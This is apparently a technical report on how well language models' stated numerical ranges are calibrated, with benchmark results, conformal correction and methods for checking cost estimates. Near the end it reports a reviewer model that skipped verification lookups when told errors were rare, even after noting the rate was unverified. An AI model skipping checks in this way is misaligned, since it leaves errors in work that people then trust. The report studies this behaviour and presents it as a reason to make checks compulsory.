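The ECE is 10 percentage points. Overconfidence, the average confidence minus the overall accuracy, is only 78% − 76% = 2 points, because the model's confidence was too high for some claims and too low for others.

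A set of 90% ranges acts as a single group in this table, so if they contain 75% of the results, the gap is 15 points. But expected calibration error (ECE) does not measure width, and a model that judges a given claim well may still be bad at choosing the limits of a range. Coverage can also mislead. If half of a firm's ranges are so wide that they never miss and the other half contain 80% of their results, overall coverage is exactly 90%, and the firm may not notice that the narrow ranges are the ones for its biggest jobs.

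A model's confidence also depends on whose answer it is rating. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate their confidence in each of the four options in multiple-choice questions, so the ratings for each question should have added up to 100%. They added up to between 135% and 243% when the user had supplied the answer, and to between 198% and 315% when it appeared as the model's own. Asking a model how sure it is of a figure it has just produced is therefore a weak check.

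### A thousand questions from the news

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026) is one large direct test of stated ranges. It used 1,000 questions written from news articles, all with numerical answers, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage in ounces. Eleven models had to give 90% ranges in three settings: with no other information, with some background, and with a tool for searching about 320,000 earlier articles. The table shows the coverage of eight of the models with the search tool.

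| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.5% |

No model reached 90%. The best missed about twice as often as the 10% expected of a 90% range, and the weakest nearly four times as often. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of each percentage is about 1.5 points, so chance can't explain the shortfall, though it could explain the order of the second to fifth models in the table.

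The ranking of the models changes when the score also counts the width of their ranges. Opus 4.6's ranges contained fewer results than GPT-5.4's, but its logarithmic score was better, at 7.00 against 7.32 (lower is better). Both scores are poor. If every range had contained its result, an average of 7 would mean that the upper limit was typically about 1,100 times the lower one, so large misses probably account for most of each score. Some of these misses may be errors of scale. A range that is off by a factor of 1,000 because the model answered in thousands adds about 138 to the score for that question.

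Coverage fell as the answers grew. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of the answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and several models' ranges contained less than half of the latter. The cost of a building in dollars falls in that last group. Stating the cost in millions may not help, because it is unclear whether coverage fell because of the size of the numbers or the kinds of quantities that large numbers measure.

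More reasoning mostly helped. The table shows coverage at three levels of effort in the setting with background information.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% |

Searching improved the open-weight models most. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 had slightly lower coverage with the search tool than with the background text at every level of effort. Across all models, coverage was about 86% when the model stopped after one round of searching and 65% when it took five. Qin and Andriushchenko think this is because harder questions lead to more searching, not because searching does harm. A long search is therefore a reason to distrust the resulting range.

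All the models gave wider ranges, relative to the answer, where their estimates were further off. The widths therefore partly reflected how hard the questions were, but the ranges did not widen enough. Qin and Andriushchenko also asked three of the models for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. The ranges widened at each level, but again not enough, and the shortfall in coverage grew.

The prompt has to name a confidence level. When it didn't, coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Opus 4.6. The models may not have been overconfident, since that coverage would be about right for two-in-three ranges. A reader who receives "$0.9 to $1.1 million" with no percentage can't tell how likely the range is to contain the true value.

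These results come from news questions. About a quarter concern business, finance and technology, 12% infrastructure and transport, and the rest politics, sport, crime and other subjects. None involves estimating a project from its drawings. Some are hardly forecasts, because the answer was already settled. One published example is about the yearly climate finance that developed countries agreed to provide by 2035, which governments set at $300 billion in November 2024. Questions like that raise coverage, so on open questions the models' ranges may contain the true value less often than the table suggests.

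### Confidence that moves too little

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) studied confidence in single answers. It used a preregistered analysis plan and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, covering general knowledge, science, logic, reading, detecting false answers and life expectancy. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Weighting the detailed results by number of questions lowers these averages to about 81% and 72%, but the gap is still nine points.

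The average combines overconfidence and underconfidence. On logic puzzles from a law school admission test, GPT-4o was 86% confident and 36% correct. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, the reasoning model o3 was 76% confident and 98% correct.

The life expectancy questions are the closest to estimating. A model was given a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at which they would die, and gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers fixed the width of the range and the model chose the confidence, which is the reverse of the usual request. The true probabilities came from US life tables. The models' confidence rose with the margin, but by much less than it should have. For a margin of one year, their average stated probability was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, the figures were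 80.5% and 92.0%.

| On life expectancy | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 3.7 points | 15.0 points |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidence stated as a multiple of 5% | 61% | 91% |

The best possible guesses would have been within the margin 56.8% of the time, so both groups guessed ages almost equally well. They differed in how well they judged their odds of being within the margin. Memorization may explain part of that difference. Michael and colleagues had another model check the answers for signs that they drew on the actual life tables. It found strong signs in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but in none from GPT-4o. Among answers without such signs, confidence still rose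 too little as the margin widened.

People make the same error, being too sure on hard questions and not sure enough on easy ones. Michael and colleagues take this finding from earlier psychology research and tested no people themselves, so their study doesn't show whether models are better or worse calibrated than human estimators. For ranges, a rough comparison is possible. Alpert and Raiffa found that about 40% of untrained students' 98% ranges missed the true value. Using different questions, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Overconfident* that about 35% of small, older models' 99% ranges missed it.

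### Results for newer models

Two papers from November 2026 tested later models and reached different conclusions. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the published plans of economic experiments and asked them to estimate the size of each effect, with an 80% range. The experiments' results came out after the models' training data ended. For five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the ranges contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results. For GPT-5.1, they contained 65.3%. Wider ranges also went with larger errors, as they should.

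*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used simulated worlds instead. The researchers ran a simulation partway, described its state to a model in text, and then replayed the rest 1,000 times to get the true spread of outcomes. In a strategy game with five competing civilisations, 24 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, gave ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile. These 90% ranges contained between 22% and 77% of the outcomes, depending on the model.

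Most of the quantities in the game grew strongly after the starting point, and the models set their upper limits too low. At the longest horizon, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, compared with 25% for a calibrated forecast. The models made the same error on historical measles outbreaks in the United States, where 82% of outcomes were above the 75th percentile after 20 weeks. A range can fail this way because it is too narrow or in the wrong place, and coverage alone doesn't show which. A simple forecast that assumed the same growth as in the other games beat every model.

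The conditions differed in ways that could explain the disagreement. Vivalt ran the models at or near the highest reasoning effort and gave them detailed plans. Lee and colleagues asked for the lowest effort available, and their text summary left out much of what determined the outcome. A project estimate made from a short brief looks more like the Lee study, particularly if the final cost tends to grow.

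### Costs, weeks and salaries

Few tests come closer to project work. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) had five models run a simulated manufacturing business, built from real company data, for 24 weeks. It then replayed each run up to a given week and asked the same model for ranges for the remaining cost in dollars, time in weeks and storage use. The ranges contained the true value 50% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, 25% for GPT-5.2 Instant, and 17% each for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B. The models gave lower and upper limits without a confidence level, so these figures cannot be compared with a 90% target.

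The direction of the misses is more informative. In all 20 combinations of model and task, which also included coding and puzzles, the models underestimated what remained more often than they overestimated it. For dollar costs, extrapolating from the spending so far was often as accurate as the middle of the model's range. A project manager can make that comparison in a spreadsheet before trusting a model's forecast of the cost to complete.

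In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked older models for probability distributions for 178 averages, such as the typical salary for a certain kind of job. On salaries, the central estimate of OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than the average of five randomly drawn records only 37% of the time, and closer than the average of thirty records 9% of the time. The models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. An estimator who needs an hourly rate will probably do better with a few recent payslips than with a model's estimate from memory, however narrow its range.

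### How many finished projects a firm needs

None of these tests compares ranges with the final cost of real building projects, so a firm that wants to rely on a model's 90% ranges has to check them on its own work. It needs enough projects to notice if the ranges contain the final cost only 75% of the time, which is about the coverage the better models achieved on news questions.

If the ranges are calibrated and the projects are independent, the number of misses among n projects follows a binomial distribution with a 10% chance of a miss on each project. The firm can set an alarm at a number of misses that a calibrated model would reach no more than 5% of the time, then calculate how often a model with 75% coverage would reach it.

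| Finished projects | Alarm if this many fall outside | False alarm if coverage is 90% | Alarm if coverage is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1% | 22% |
| 20 | 5 | 4% | 59% |
| 30 | 7 | 3% | 65% |
| 40 | 8 | 4% | 82% |
| 60 | 11 | 3% | 91% |

With ten projects, the firm would miss the shortfall in coverage nearly four times in five. It needs about 40 for an 80% chance of detecting it. Smaller shortfalls take more projects to detect, with roughly 250 needed to tell 85% coverage from 90%. Even with 40 projects, if 30 results fall inside their ranges, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%.

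Real projects are rarely independent. Projects from the same year share the same rise in steel prices, and projects priced from the same list share its mistakes. If n projects come in groups of m, and misses within a group have a correlation of ρ, they give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent projects. Forty projects in eight groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3, are equivalent to about 18 independent ones. The same problem limited Vivalt's study, which had up to 1,459 questions from at most 36 papers. Only GPT-5.1's coverage was clearly different from 80%.

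Few firms can wait for 40 new projects to finish, and by then they would be using a different model. They can replay old projects instead, as they can for durations, giving the model only the early documents and using the same prompt, confidence level and reasoning effort as in live work. The files must exclude the final accounts, and the firm should decide beforehand how to treat jobs whose scope the client changed. The same replay can test estimate classes, whose published ranges should contain about 80% of actual costs. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes plans to attach such ranges to its cost estimates for fusion plants.

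It also helps to record which side of the range each miss falls on. A calibrated 90% range should be too low about as often as it is too high, so 40 projects should produce about two misses in each direction. If eight projects fall outside their ranges and all eight cost more than the upper limit, the ranges are too low. Widening them equally on both sides would add unneeded room at the lower end.

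## Why models state ranges that are too narrow, and how to correct them

If a firm finds that a model's ranges miss the actual value too often, it can ask for the ranges differently or widen them by an amount learned from past misses. Asking differently helps only if the model has the right information but states it badly. Widening works whatever the cause, but it requires records of finished projects.

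### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

In October 2025, Epstein and colleagues proposed an explanation for the narrow ranges and a way to correct them, based on a benchmark they call FermiEval. Its 1,000 questions come from Science Olympiad, a school competition, and each answer is the exponent of a power of ten. For example, the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania is 10^13, so the answer is 13. The team used half of the questions to fit corrections and half to test them. They asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, all since replaced, for ranges at several confidence levels. The models' 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time, and raising the requested confidence level hardly changed how often the ranges contained the answer.

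The researchers' explanation is that a model has a full spread of possible answers to a question but uses only a slice of it each time it replies, and treats the slice as the whole. The slice holds a fixed share β of the probability, and its position varies at random between replies. If the full spread is right and the user asks for a range with confidence 1 − α, it follows that:

coverage = β × (1 − α)

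Coverage can then never exceed β, whatever confidence level the user requests. The table compares GPT-4o mini's results with this formula, using a β of 0.65.

| Requested confidence | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured coverage | 63% | 59% | 64% |
| Coverage from the formula | 59% | 62% | 64% |

The fit is fair, but Epstein and colleagues devised the hypothesis to explain this flat pattern, so the pattern is not independent evidence for it. Assuming that a model always gives ranges with 62% coverage, whatever level is requested, would fit the data at least as well. The answer format may also have contributed to the pattern, because both limits had to be whole powers of ten and slightly wider ranges would not have shown up in the answers. β may also differ for every model and question, so almost any shortfall in coverage is compatible with the hypothesis.

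The hypothesis does make one testable prediction, which is that pooling many replies in the right way recovers the correct range. Suppose a model's full spread for a job's cost is uniform from $1 million to $2 million, so the correct 90% range is $1.05 to $1.95 million. With a β of 0.65, each reply gives a range about $0.59 million wide, which might start anywhere from $1.03 to $1.38 million. Averaging the limits from many replies gives $1.21 to $1.79 million, which is no wider than a single reply's range. But taking the 5th percentile of the lower limits and the 95th percentile of the upper limits gives $1.05 to $1.95 million. Epstein and colleagues proved that this works for any β if the hypothesis is true, but they never tried it on a model. A firm could test it by asking a model for each finished project's cost range twenty or more times and checking how often the pooled ranges contain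 the actual cost.

### Other possible causes

An appendix to the same paper suggests that such slices might arise because a model settles on assumptions as it reasons, and its range then reflects only the remaining uncertainty. If a brief for an office refurbishment does not mention air conditioning, the model may assume in one reply that the old system stays and give $0.9 to $1.1 million, then assume a new system in another and give $1.3 to $1.5 million. Each range may be reasonable for its assumption but too narrow for the brief.

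Results from newer models suggest that written reasoning is not the only cause of narrow ranges. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 400 population statistics, such as how common diabetes is in a given country. The 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Two models that do not reason before answering were about as overconfident as the others. More reasoning effort widened the ranges without significantly improving coverage, though it mostly helped on the news questions that Qin and Andriushchenko used.

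The wording of the questions may partly explain this very low coverage. One published prompt asks for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". In statistics, that phrase usually describes a survey's sampling error, which can be a percentage point or two for a large survey. A model that interpreted it this way would give a much narrower range than one asked where the true figure might lie. Someone who wants a cost range should therefore ask for two limits that the final cost has a 90% chance of falling between.

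Models may also imitate how people write about confidence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that hedging phrases may reflect a learned communication style more than the model's actual uncertainty. The same could be true of numerical ranges, since Alpert and Raiffa's students also gave ranges that were far too narrow. None of these studies distinguishes this explanation from the tunnel hypothesis.

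### Measuring the model's own spread

If a model's stated range is narrower than its underlying spread, a user can ignore the statement and measure the spread. The simplest method is repeated sampling:

1. Ask for a single best figure, in a fresh conversation each time.
2. Repeat this at least 19 times.
3. Use the lowest and highest answers as the limits.

If a model answers the same question 19 times, its next answer will fall between the lowest and highest of those answers 90% of the time on average. With five answers, the figure is 67%. Epstein and colleagues describe a refinement that also adjusts the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's replies vary, until the ranges contain the correct answer as often as intended on questions with known answers. They did not run it because of the cost of generating so many replies.

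There is better evidence that repeated sampling improves the point estimate. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight estimation tasks, using 960 prompts. Pooling replies, within one model or across all three, lowered the mean absolute percentage error by up to 37 percentage points. As on the news questions, errors tended to be larger when the stated range was wider (rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.57).

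Token probabilities can give the spread from a single reply. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token as it writes a number, and some vendors show users the most likely ones. Suppose a user asks for a cost in whole units of $100,000 and the model assigns 35% to 11, 25% to 12, 18% to 13, 9% to 10 and 7% to 14. Adding the most likely values until their total passes 90% takes all five, so the 90% range is $1.0 to $1.4 million. Epstein and colleagues applied this method to powers of ten on GPT-4o mini, the only commercial model they tested that showed enough probabilities. Coverage rose to 85% for 90% ranges, 89% for 95% ranges and 90% for 99% ranges. The interval score improved at the two higher levels but got worse at 90%, so some of the extra coverage came from ranges that were wider than necessary.

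The method suits short numbers. A figure such as 1,240,000 takes several tokens, and *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) explains that vendors report probabilities only along the sequence the model wrote. The method therefore slightly understates the spread over complete numbers. If the model reasons before answering, the probabilities also depend on the assumptions it made.

A probe estimates the spread of a model's possible answers from its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the input, before it writes anything. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave the open model Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue and sampled 100 continuations of each. They trained small neural networks to predict the percentiles of those samples from the activations. On generated series, the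 probe's 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's own answers. Coverage was 82% on kinds of real data left out of the training, and 68% when the probe had learned only from generated series. Each model needs its own probe, and vendors of commercial models do not provide the access to activations that a probe requires.

That 91% is the share of the model's answers inside the range, so it doesn't measure how often the range contains the true value. Repeated sampling and token probabilities have the same limitation. If a model always gives the same wrong price, all three methods produce a narrow range around that price.

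### Widening ranges by past misses

Conformal prediction compares ranges with actual results instead. It needs a set of finished projects for which the model has given 90% ranges from the early documents. Each project's score is the distance by which its actual cost fell outside the range. If the cost fell inside, the score is negative, and its size is the distance to the nearer limit. Here are four of the 19 projects, in thousands of dollars.

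| Project | Stated range | Actual cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 to 1,100 | 1,040 | −60 |
| B | 450 to 560 | 575 | 15 |
| C | 1,200 to 1,500 | 1,160 | 40 |
| D | 700 to 820 | 970 | 150 |

Suppose the 19 scores, in order, are −60, −55, −48, −41, −37, −30, −26, −22, −18, −12, −9, −5, −2, 8, 15, 24, 40, 70 and 150. Thirteen are negative, so the stated ranges had a coverage of 68%. With n past projects, the method takes the score at position k, rounded up to a whole number:

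k = (1 − α) × (n + 1)

For 19 projects and 90% ranges, k is 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18, and the 18th smallest score is $70,000. The firm then moves both limits of any new range outward by that amount. If the model gives $900,000 to $1,100,000 for the next job, the corrected range is $830,000 to $1,170,000.

The rule works because the next project's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among the 20 scores, so it has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being one of the 18 smallest. This is true regardless of how the model arrived at its ranges or how the costs are distributed.

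A 90% range needs at least nine past projects. With nine, k is 9, so the correction is the largest score. With eight, k rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth score. The largest of the eight scores would not be enough, because the new project would score higher than all eight one time in nine, or 11% of the time, and a 90% range allows only 10%.

| Confidence | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
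| Fewest past projects | 4 | 9 | 19 | 99 |

These are bare minimums. The 90% is an average over all the sets of projects a firm might have had, and a set whose estimates happened to be unusually accurate can produce ranges that are too narrow. With 19 projects, the corrected ranges have an 8% chance of covering less than 80% of future costs. With nine projects, the chance is 13%.

Adding the same dollar amount to every range works only when jobs are similar in size, because $70,000 is a small adjustment on a $10 million job. One remedy is to work with the logarithms of the limits and costs. Hobor and colleagues instead divided each point estimate's error by the width of the stated range, so the model's wider ranges were widened more.

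If most misses are overruns, a firm can score the two ends of the range separately and allow a 5% miss rate at each. This requires at least 19 projects, but it can raise the upper limit while barely changing the lower one.

On FermiEval, this conformal correction brought coverage close to the requested level for every commercial model. The average interval score fell by 25% for 90% ranges and 59% for 99% ranges. But the correction adds no information about the answer, and the scores were still poor. At the 90% level they averaged about 22 powers of ten, which means the ranges were very wide, some misses were still huge, or both.

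Hobor and colleagues' correction also brought most coverage figures close to 95%, but they report that ranges had to be two to five times wider. The increase is larger by their own formula, which adds the multiplier times the old width on each side of the estimate. A multiplier of 2 makes a range four times as wide, and a multiplier of 5 makes it ten times as wide. They recommend at least 15 past cases for each model and subject, which is enough for a 90% range but not for the 95% ranges in their study.

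### When past projects stop being a guide

The guarantee depends on the past projects and the new one being exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely before anyone knows the results. The projects can differ in size and location, but a large miss must be no more likely for the new project than it was for the old ones.

Inflation breaks this condition. Suppose rising prices add $80,000 to every job, and the model's ranges still reflect the old prices. A job that would have cost $1,100,000, the stated upper limit in the example, now costs $1,180,000 and falls outside even the corrected range. The correction does not account for the increase because it is based on projects finished before prices rose. A firm can use a price index to restate old costs at current prices. It should then rerun the model with current price lists, so that the scores reflect the conditions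 under which the firm will use the model.

The condition also fails when the type of project changes. Scores from nineteen schools are little help in predicting how far a model will miss on a hospital, and scores from detailed designs do not apply to a one-paragraph brief. A firm that works on several types can keep separate scores for each, but then needs nine projects of each type. The old scores also stop applying when the firm changes the model, the prompt or the files the model receives, because they were measured on ranges produced by the previous setup.

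Some versions of the method adjust the amount of widening as each result comes in, so ranges grow after a run of misses. These versions suit weekly sales forecasts better than building cost estimates, because a building's final cost may not be known for years.

### Building a range from the parts of an estimate

A range can also come from simulating the estimate's inputs. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic AI and LLM-Based Framework for Probabilistic Cost Estimation*, tried this on three buildings: a concert hall, an exhibition veranda and a teaching building. Each had a building information model (a digital record of its components), spreadsheets, supplier quotations and contract texts. Agents running on GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, matched items that had different names in different files, such as "HRB400 rebar" and "Grade 400 steel bar". They also chose probability distributions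 for uncertain items, such as a triangular one where a supplier had given a lowest, most likely and highest price. An ordinary program then drew 10,000 combinations of costs.

| Method | Coverage of 90% ranges | Average width, as share of actual cost | Mean absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and simulation | 86% | 28% | 12.5% |
| Cost engineer with simulation software | 74% | 52% | 18.7% |
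| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 62% | 45% | 27.4% |

The pipeline had no conformal step, so its coverage came from the choice of distributions. It seems to help not to leave that choice to the model in the form of a single stated range, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The 86% cannot be a share of three buildings, so it is presumably a share of the 731 cost items in them. Items in the same building share suppliers and a contractor. Even if misses within a building had a correlation of only 0.05, the 731 items would be about as informative as 56 independent ones. One engineer also supplied all the manual estimates.

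The published error figures also conflict. Wu and colleagues report that the pipeline's errors had a mean of 1.2% and a standard deviation of 7.5%. With those values, the mean absolute error cannot exceed about 7.6%, but the table gives 12.5%. The two figures may describe different sets of errors, such as errors for whole buildings and for single items, but Wu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

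A client also needs a range for the whole building, and good ranges for the items do not guarantee a good range for the total. Suppose an estimate has 100 equal items, each with a standard deviation of 20%. If the items vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of only 2%, because high and low items cancel. If each pair has a correlation of 0.3, for example because wages affect every item, the total's standard deviation is 11%. A simulation that leaves out this correlation will give a total range less than a fifth as wide as it should be. Wu and colleagues included some correlations and list a fuller treatment as future work. With enough finished buildings, a firm could apply conformal prediction to the simulated totals to correct for whatever the simulation omits.

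### Train on quantitative records or correct from outside?

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that adding corrections around a language model is the wrong approach. They claim that a model trained on text has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right. They also argue that text leaves out most of the underlying data. For example, a sentence reporting that a contractor's costs "rose sharply" does not contain the cost records, and even a larger model cannot recover them from that sentence.

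They put a number on this loss. If a question has m possible answers, and a description leaves η bits of uncertainty about the right one, then any model that works only from the description is wrong with a probability of at least:

(η − 1) / log₂(m − 1)

With 1,025 possible answers and 5 bits of uncertainty, the minimum error rate is 4/10, or 40%. Three employees of a company that develops "large quantitative models" propose training such models directly on an industry's records. The models would trace each output to its source data, give a calibrated range and decline to answer when the evidence is thin. A language model would only translate the user's questions and explain the results.

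The bound is correct, but it applies to a model that sees only the description. An estimator can also give the model records of past projects, and those for a few dozen projects fit easily into a prompt. Vandeventer and colleagues reply that large organisations' records do not fit. This is true of an insurer's claims but not of most contractors' cost histories.

The two sides disagree less about calibration than the title suggests. Vandeventer and colleagues accept that conformal prediction can calibrate a language model from outside, and they use it in their own design. They write that conformal ranges widen when conditions change, but only the versions that keep updating do this. The basic method loses coverage without warning, whichever kind of model it corrects.

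The stronger argument for quantitative models is that, after correction, a model trained on data from a thousand finished buildings should need narrower ranges than one trained mostly on text about buildings. A range ten times wider may be useless for a budget. Testing this would require correcting both kinds of model on the same projects and comparing their interval scores. Vandeventer and colleagues' main practical evidence is a system that detects intruders on a computer network, which does not test cost ranges. Most firms could not train a quantitative model anyway, since nineteen projects are enough to correct a range but far too few to learn construction costs from.

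Another option is to train the language model itself. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trains models to draw random numbers that follow a distribution named in the prompt. That could make repeated samples match the named distribution more closely, but someone still has to supply the right distribution for the cost being estimated.

A firm can also combine a model's estimate with a few records of its own. Renda and colleagues started with o4-mini's distribution for an average salary and used Bayes' rule to update it with five real salaries. The combined estimate was closer to the truth than an estimate from the five salaries alone 71% of the time, even though the model's own estimate was usually less accurate than the one from the salaries. This comparison covers only the central estimate, so a firm would still need to check the combined ranges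 against actual results.

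## Checking figures with software and with other models

A corrected range shows a client how far the cost may differ from the estimate, but it doesn't correct a wrong quantity or formula in the document. Checks can find some of these errors before anyone relies on the figure. The table lists five checks, starting with the one that gives the strongest evidence when a figure passes it.

| Check | What a pass proves | Errors it can catch | Errors it lets through |
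|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculating | The results follow from the inputs and formulas | Wrong products and sums, outdated pasted values | Wrong inputs, wrong formulas |
| Tracking units in software | The units are consistent | Cubic yards priced per cubic metre, a missing factor | Wrong labels, wrong formulas with the right units |
| Tracing figures to their source | The figure matches the drawing, price list or accounts | Miscopied numbers, the wrong item or year | Errors in the source, items missing from the estimate |
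| Comparing with past projects | The figure is in the usual range | Errors of scale, large omissions | Small errors, errors that past estimates share |
| Asking a second model | Nothing for certain | In principle, any error | Errors both models make, many omissions |

### Recalculating and cross-checking

Recalculating a total with the formula that produced it repeats any mistake in the formula. Checks that agents build from their own figures have the same weakness. A better test compares figures that come from different formulas but must agree. In the first section's floor slab, 30 cubic metres of concrete over 200 square metres implies a thickness of 150 millimetres, and so does 9 square metres of formwork along a 60-metre perimeter. If a model prices 40 cubic metres of concrete but keeps the 9 square metres of formwork, software can flag the mismatch without the drawing. But if the model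 misreads the thickness as 200 millimetres and uses it to calculate both quantities, they agree and the check passes.

Company accounts contain many relationships that software can check, such as the rule that assets must equal liabilities plus equity. For *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) took the accounts of 43 large US companies and made 1,942 copies, each with one altered figure. A program then tested 15 relationships that hold exactly in the originals. It raised no false alarms but found only 53% of the altered figures. It caught every error in the links between statements, 31% of those in subtotals and 14% of those in year-on-year comparisons. At the program's tightest setting, the size of the error made little difference, because a rule that covers a figure catches a change of 0.5% as easily as one of 20%, while errors in figures that no rule covers are missed whatever their size.

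Panda also tried 30 rules. They caught every error but flagged every correct set of accounts too, because some were valid only if the statements listed every item. One rule required capital expenditure to equal total investment cash flow, which is wrong for a company that makes acquisitions. A rule works only if every correct document satisfies it. In a cost estimate, the lines should always add up to the total, but a correct estimate need not have one stud per foot of wall.

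### Software that tracks units

A unit-aware library stores each number with its unit and works out the unit of every result. The Python library pint, for example, converts feet when a program adds them to metres, and stops with an error if the program adds metres to kilograms. It would also prevent the earlier mistake of multiplying a volume in cubic yards by a price per cubic metre, if someone had defined the dollar as a unit.

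The library does not check whether a label is right. It treats "gallon" as the US gallon, so an imperial quantity labeled "gallon" stays wrong. It also accepts any formula whose result has the expected unit, even if it is the wrong formula for the beam.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent research papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave the papers to twelve AI reviewers. Their own system, Skepthical, tests equations with computer algebra and pint and recalculates numbers in Python. It found 74% of the mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers, the same share as GPT-5.5 with a one-sentence prompt and no tools. The results don't show how much pint's unit tracking added.

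Running code raised the share of numerical errors that Claude Opus 4.7 found in the astrophysics papers from 79% to 91%, and of mathematical errors from 55% to 71%. There was no significant gain on the machine-learning papers. The prompts that produced these results gave detailed instructions. When the prompt only asked for a referee report, the agent had the same tools but wrote no scripts, and it found 29% of all the astrophysics errors instead of 61%. A firm should therefore make recalculation a fixed step, because a model may not run code if the step is optional.

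### Tracing figures to their source

Recalculation cannot show whether a quantity came from the right drawing. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested how well a model traces figures to company accounts. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. Lijo put one wrong figure into some of the drafts, such as a number from an earlier period or another company. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed the drafts with a tool that showed one line of one company's accounts per lookup, so nine lookups were enough to check every figure.

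The reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. In a second test, it chose how many lookups to make. Its prompt set the time for each lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at 10 hours. A full check of nine lookups therefore took 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%.

| Stated chance of an error | Expected cost of not checking | What the reviewer did |
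|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 minutes | Made no lookups in three reviews out of four |
| 5% | 30 minutes | Checked every line in 54% of reviews |
| 10% or more | 60 minutes or more | Checked every line in every review |

Ninety-six percent of the reviews involved either no lookups or all nine, whereas Lijo's model of checking predicted that effort would rise gradually with the error rate.

The reviewer's effort therefore depended on whether the stated rate was true. When Lijo told it that 3% of drafts had errors and the real figure was 30%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews. A wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. By the prompt's time estimates, this saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews the model noted that the rate was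 unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it opened a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Telling a reviewing model that a drafting system is usually right can therefore lead it to skip checks. The experiment covers one reviewer model with time estimates written into its prompt, so other reviewers may respond differently.

Zubeldia and colleagues' test of misquoted citations also supports making lookups compulsory. Skepthical always fetched the cited paper and found 47% of these errors in astrophysics. The next best system found 27%, and the Claude agent could have fetched the papers but never did. Skepthical had no such advantage on the machine-learning papers, probably because the models had already learned much of that literature in training. Models can't learn a supplier's current price list from training, so prices resemble the astrophysics case.

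Tracing starts from figures in the draft, so it cannot find missing ones. A reviewer also has to check that each item on the drawings has a line in the estimate, as the verification pass in Handoff's takeoff system does.

### Comparing with past projects

Comparing an estimate with past jobs can expose an error even when its cause is unknown, but only if the error is large. Suppose the cost per square metre of a firm's past slabs, at today's prices, has a standard deviation of 15% of the average, and the firm queries any estimate more than 30% from that average. If the costs follow a bell curve, the chance that each workbook mistake described earlier leads to a query is roughly as follows.

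| Mistake | Effect on the total | Chance of a query |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% |
| Contingency leaves out overhead and profit | −1.5% | 5% |
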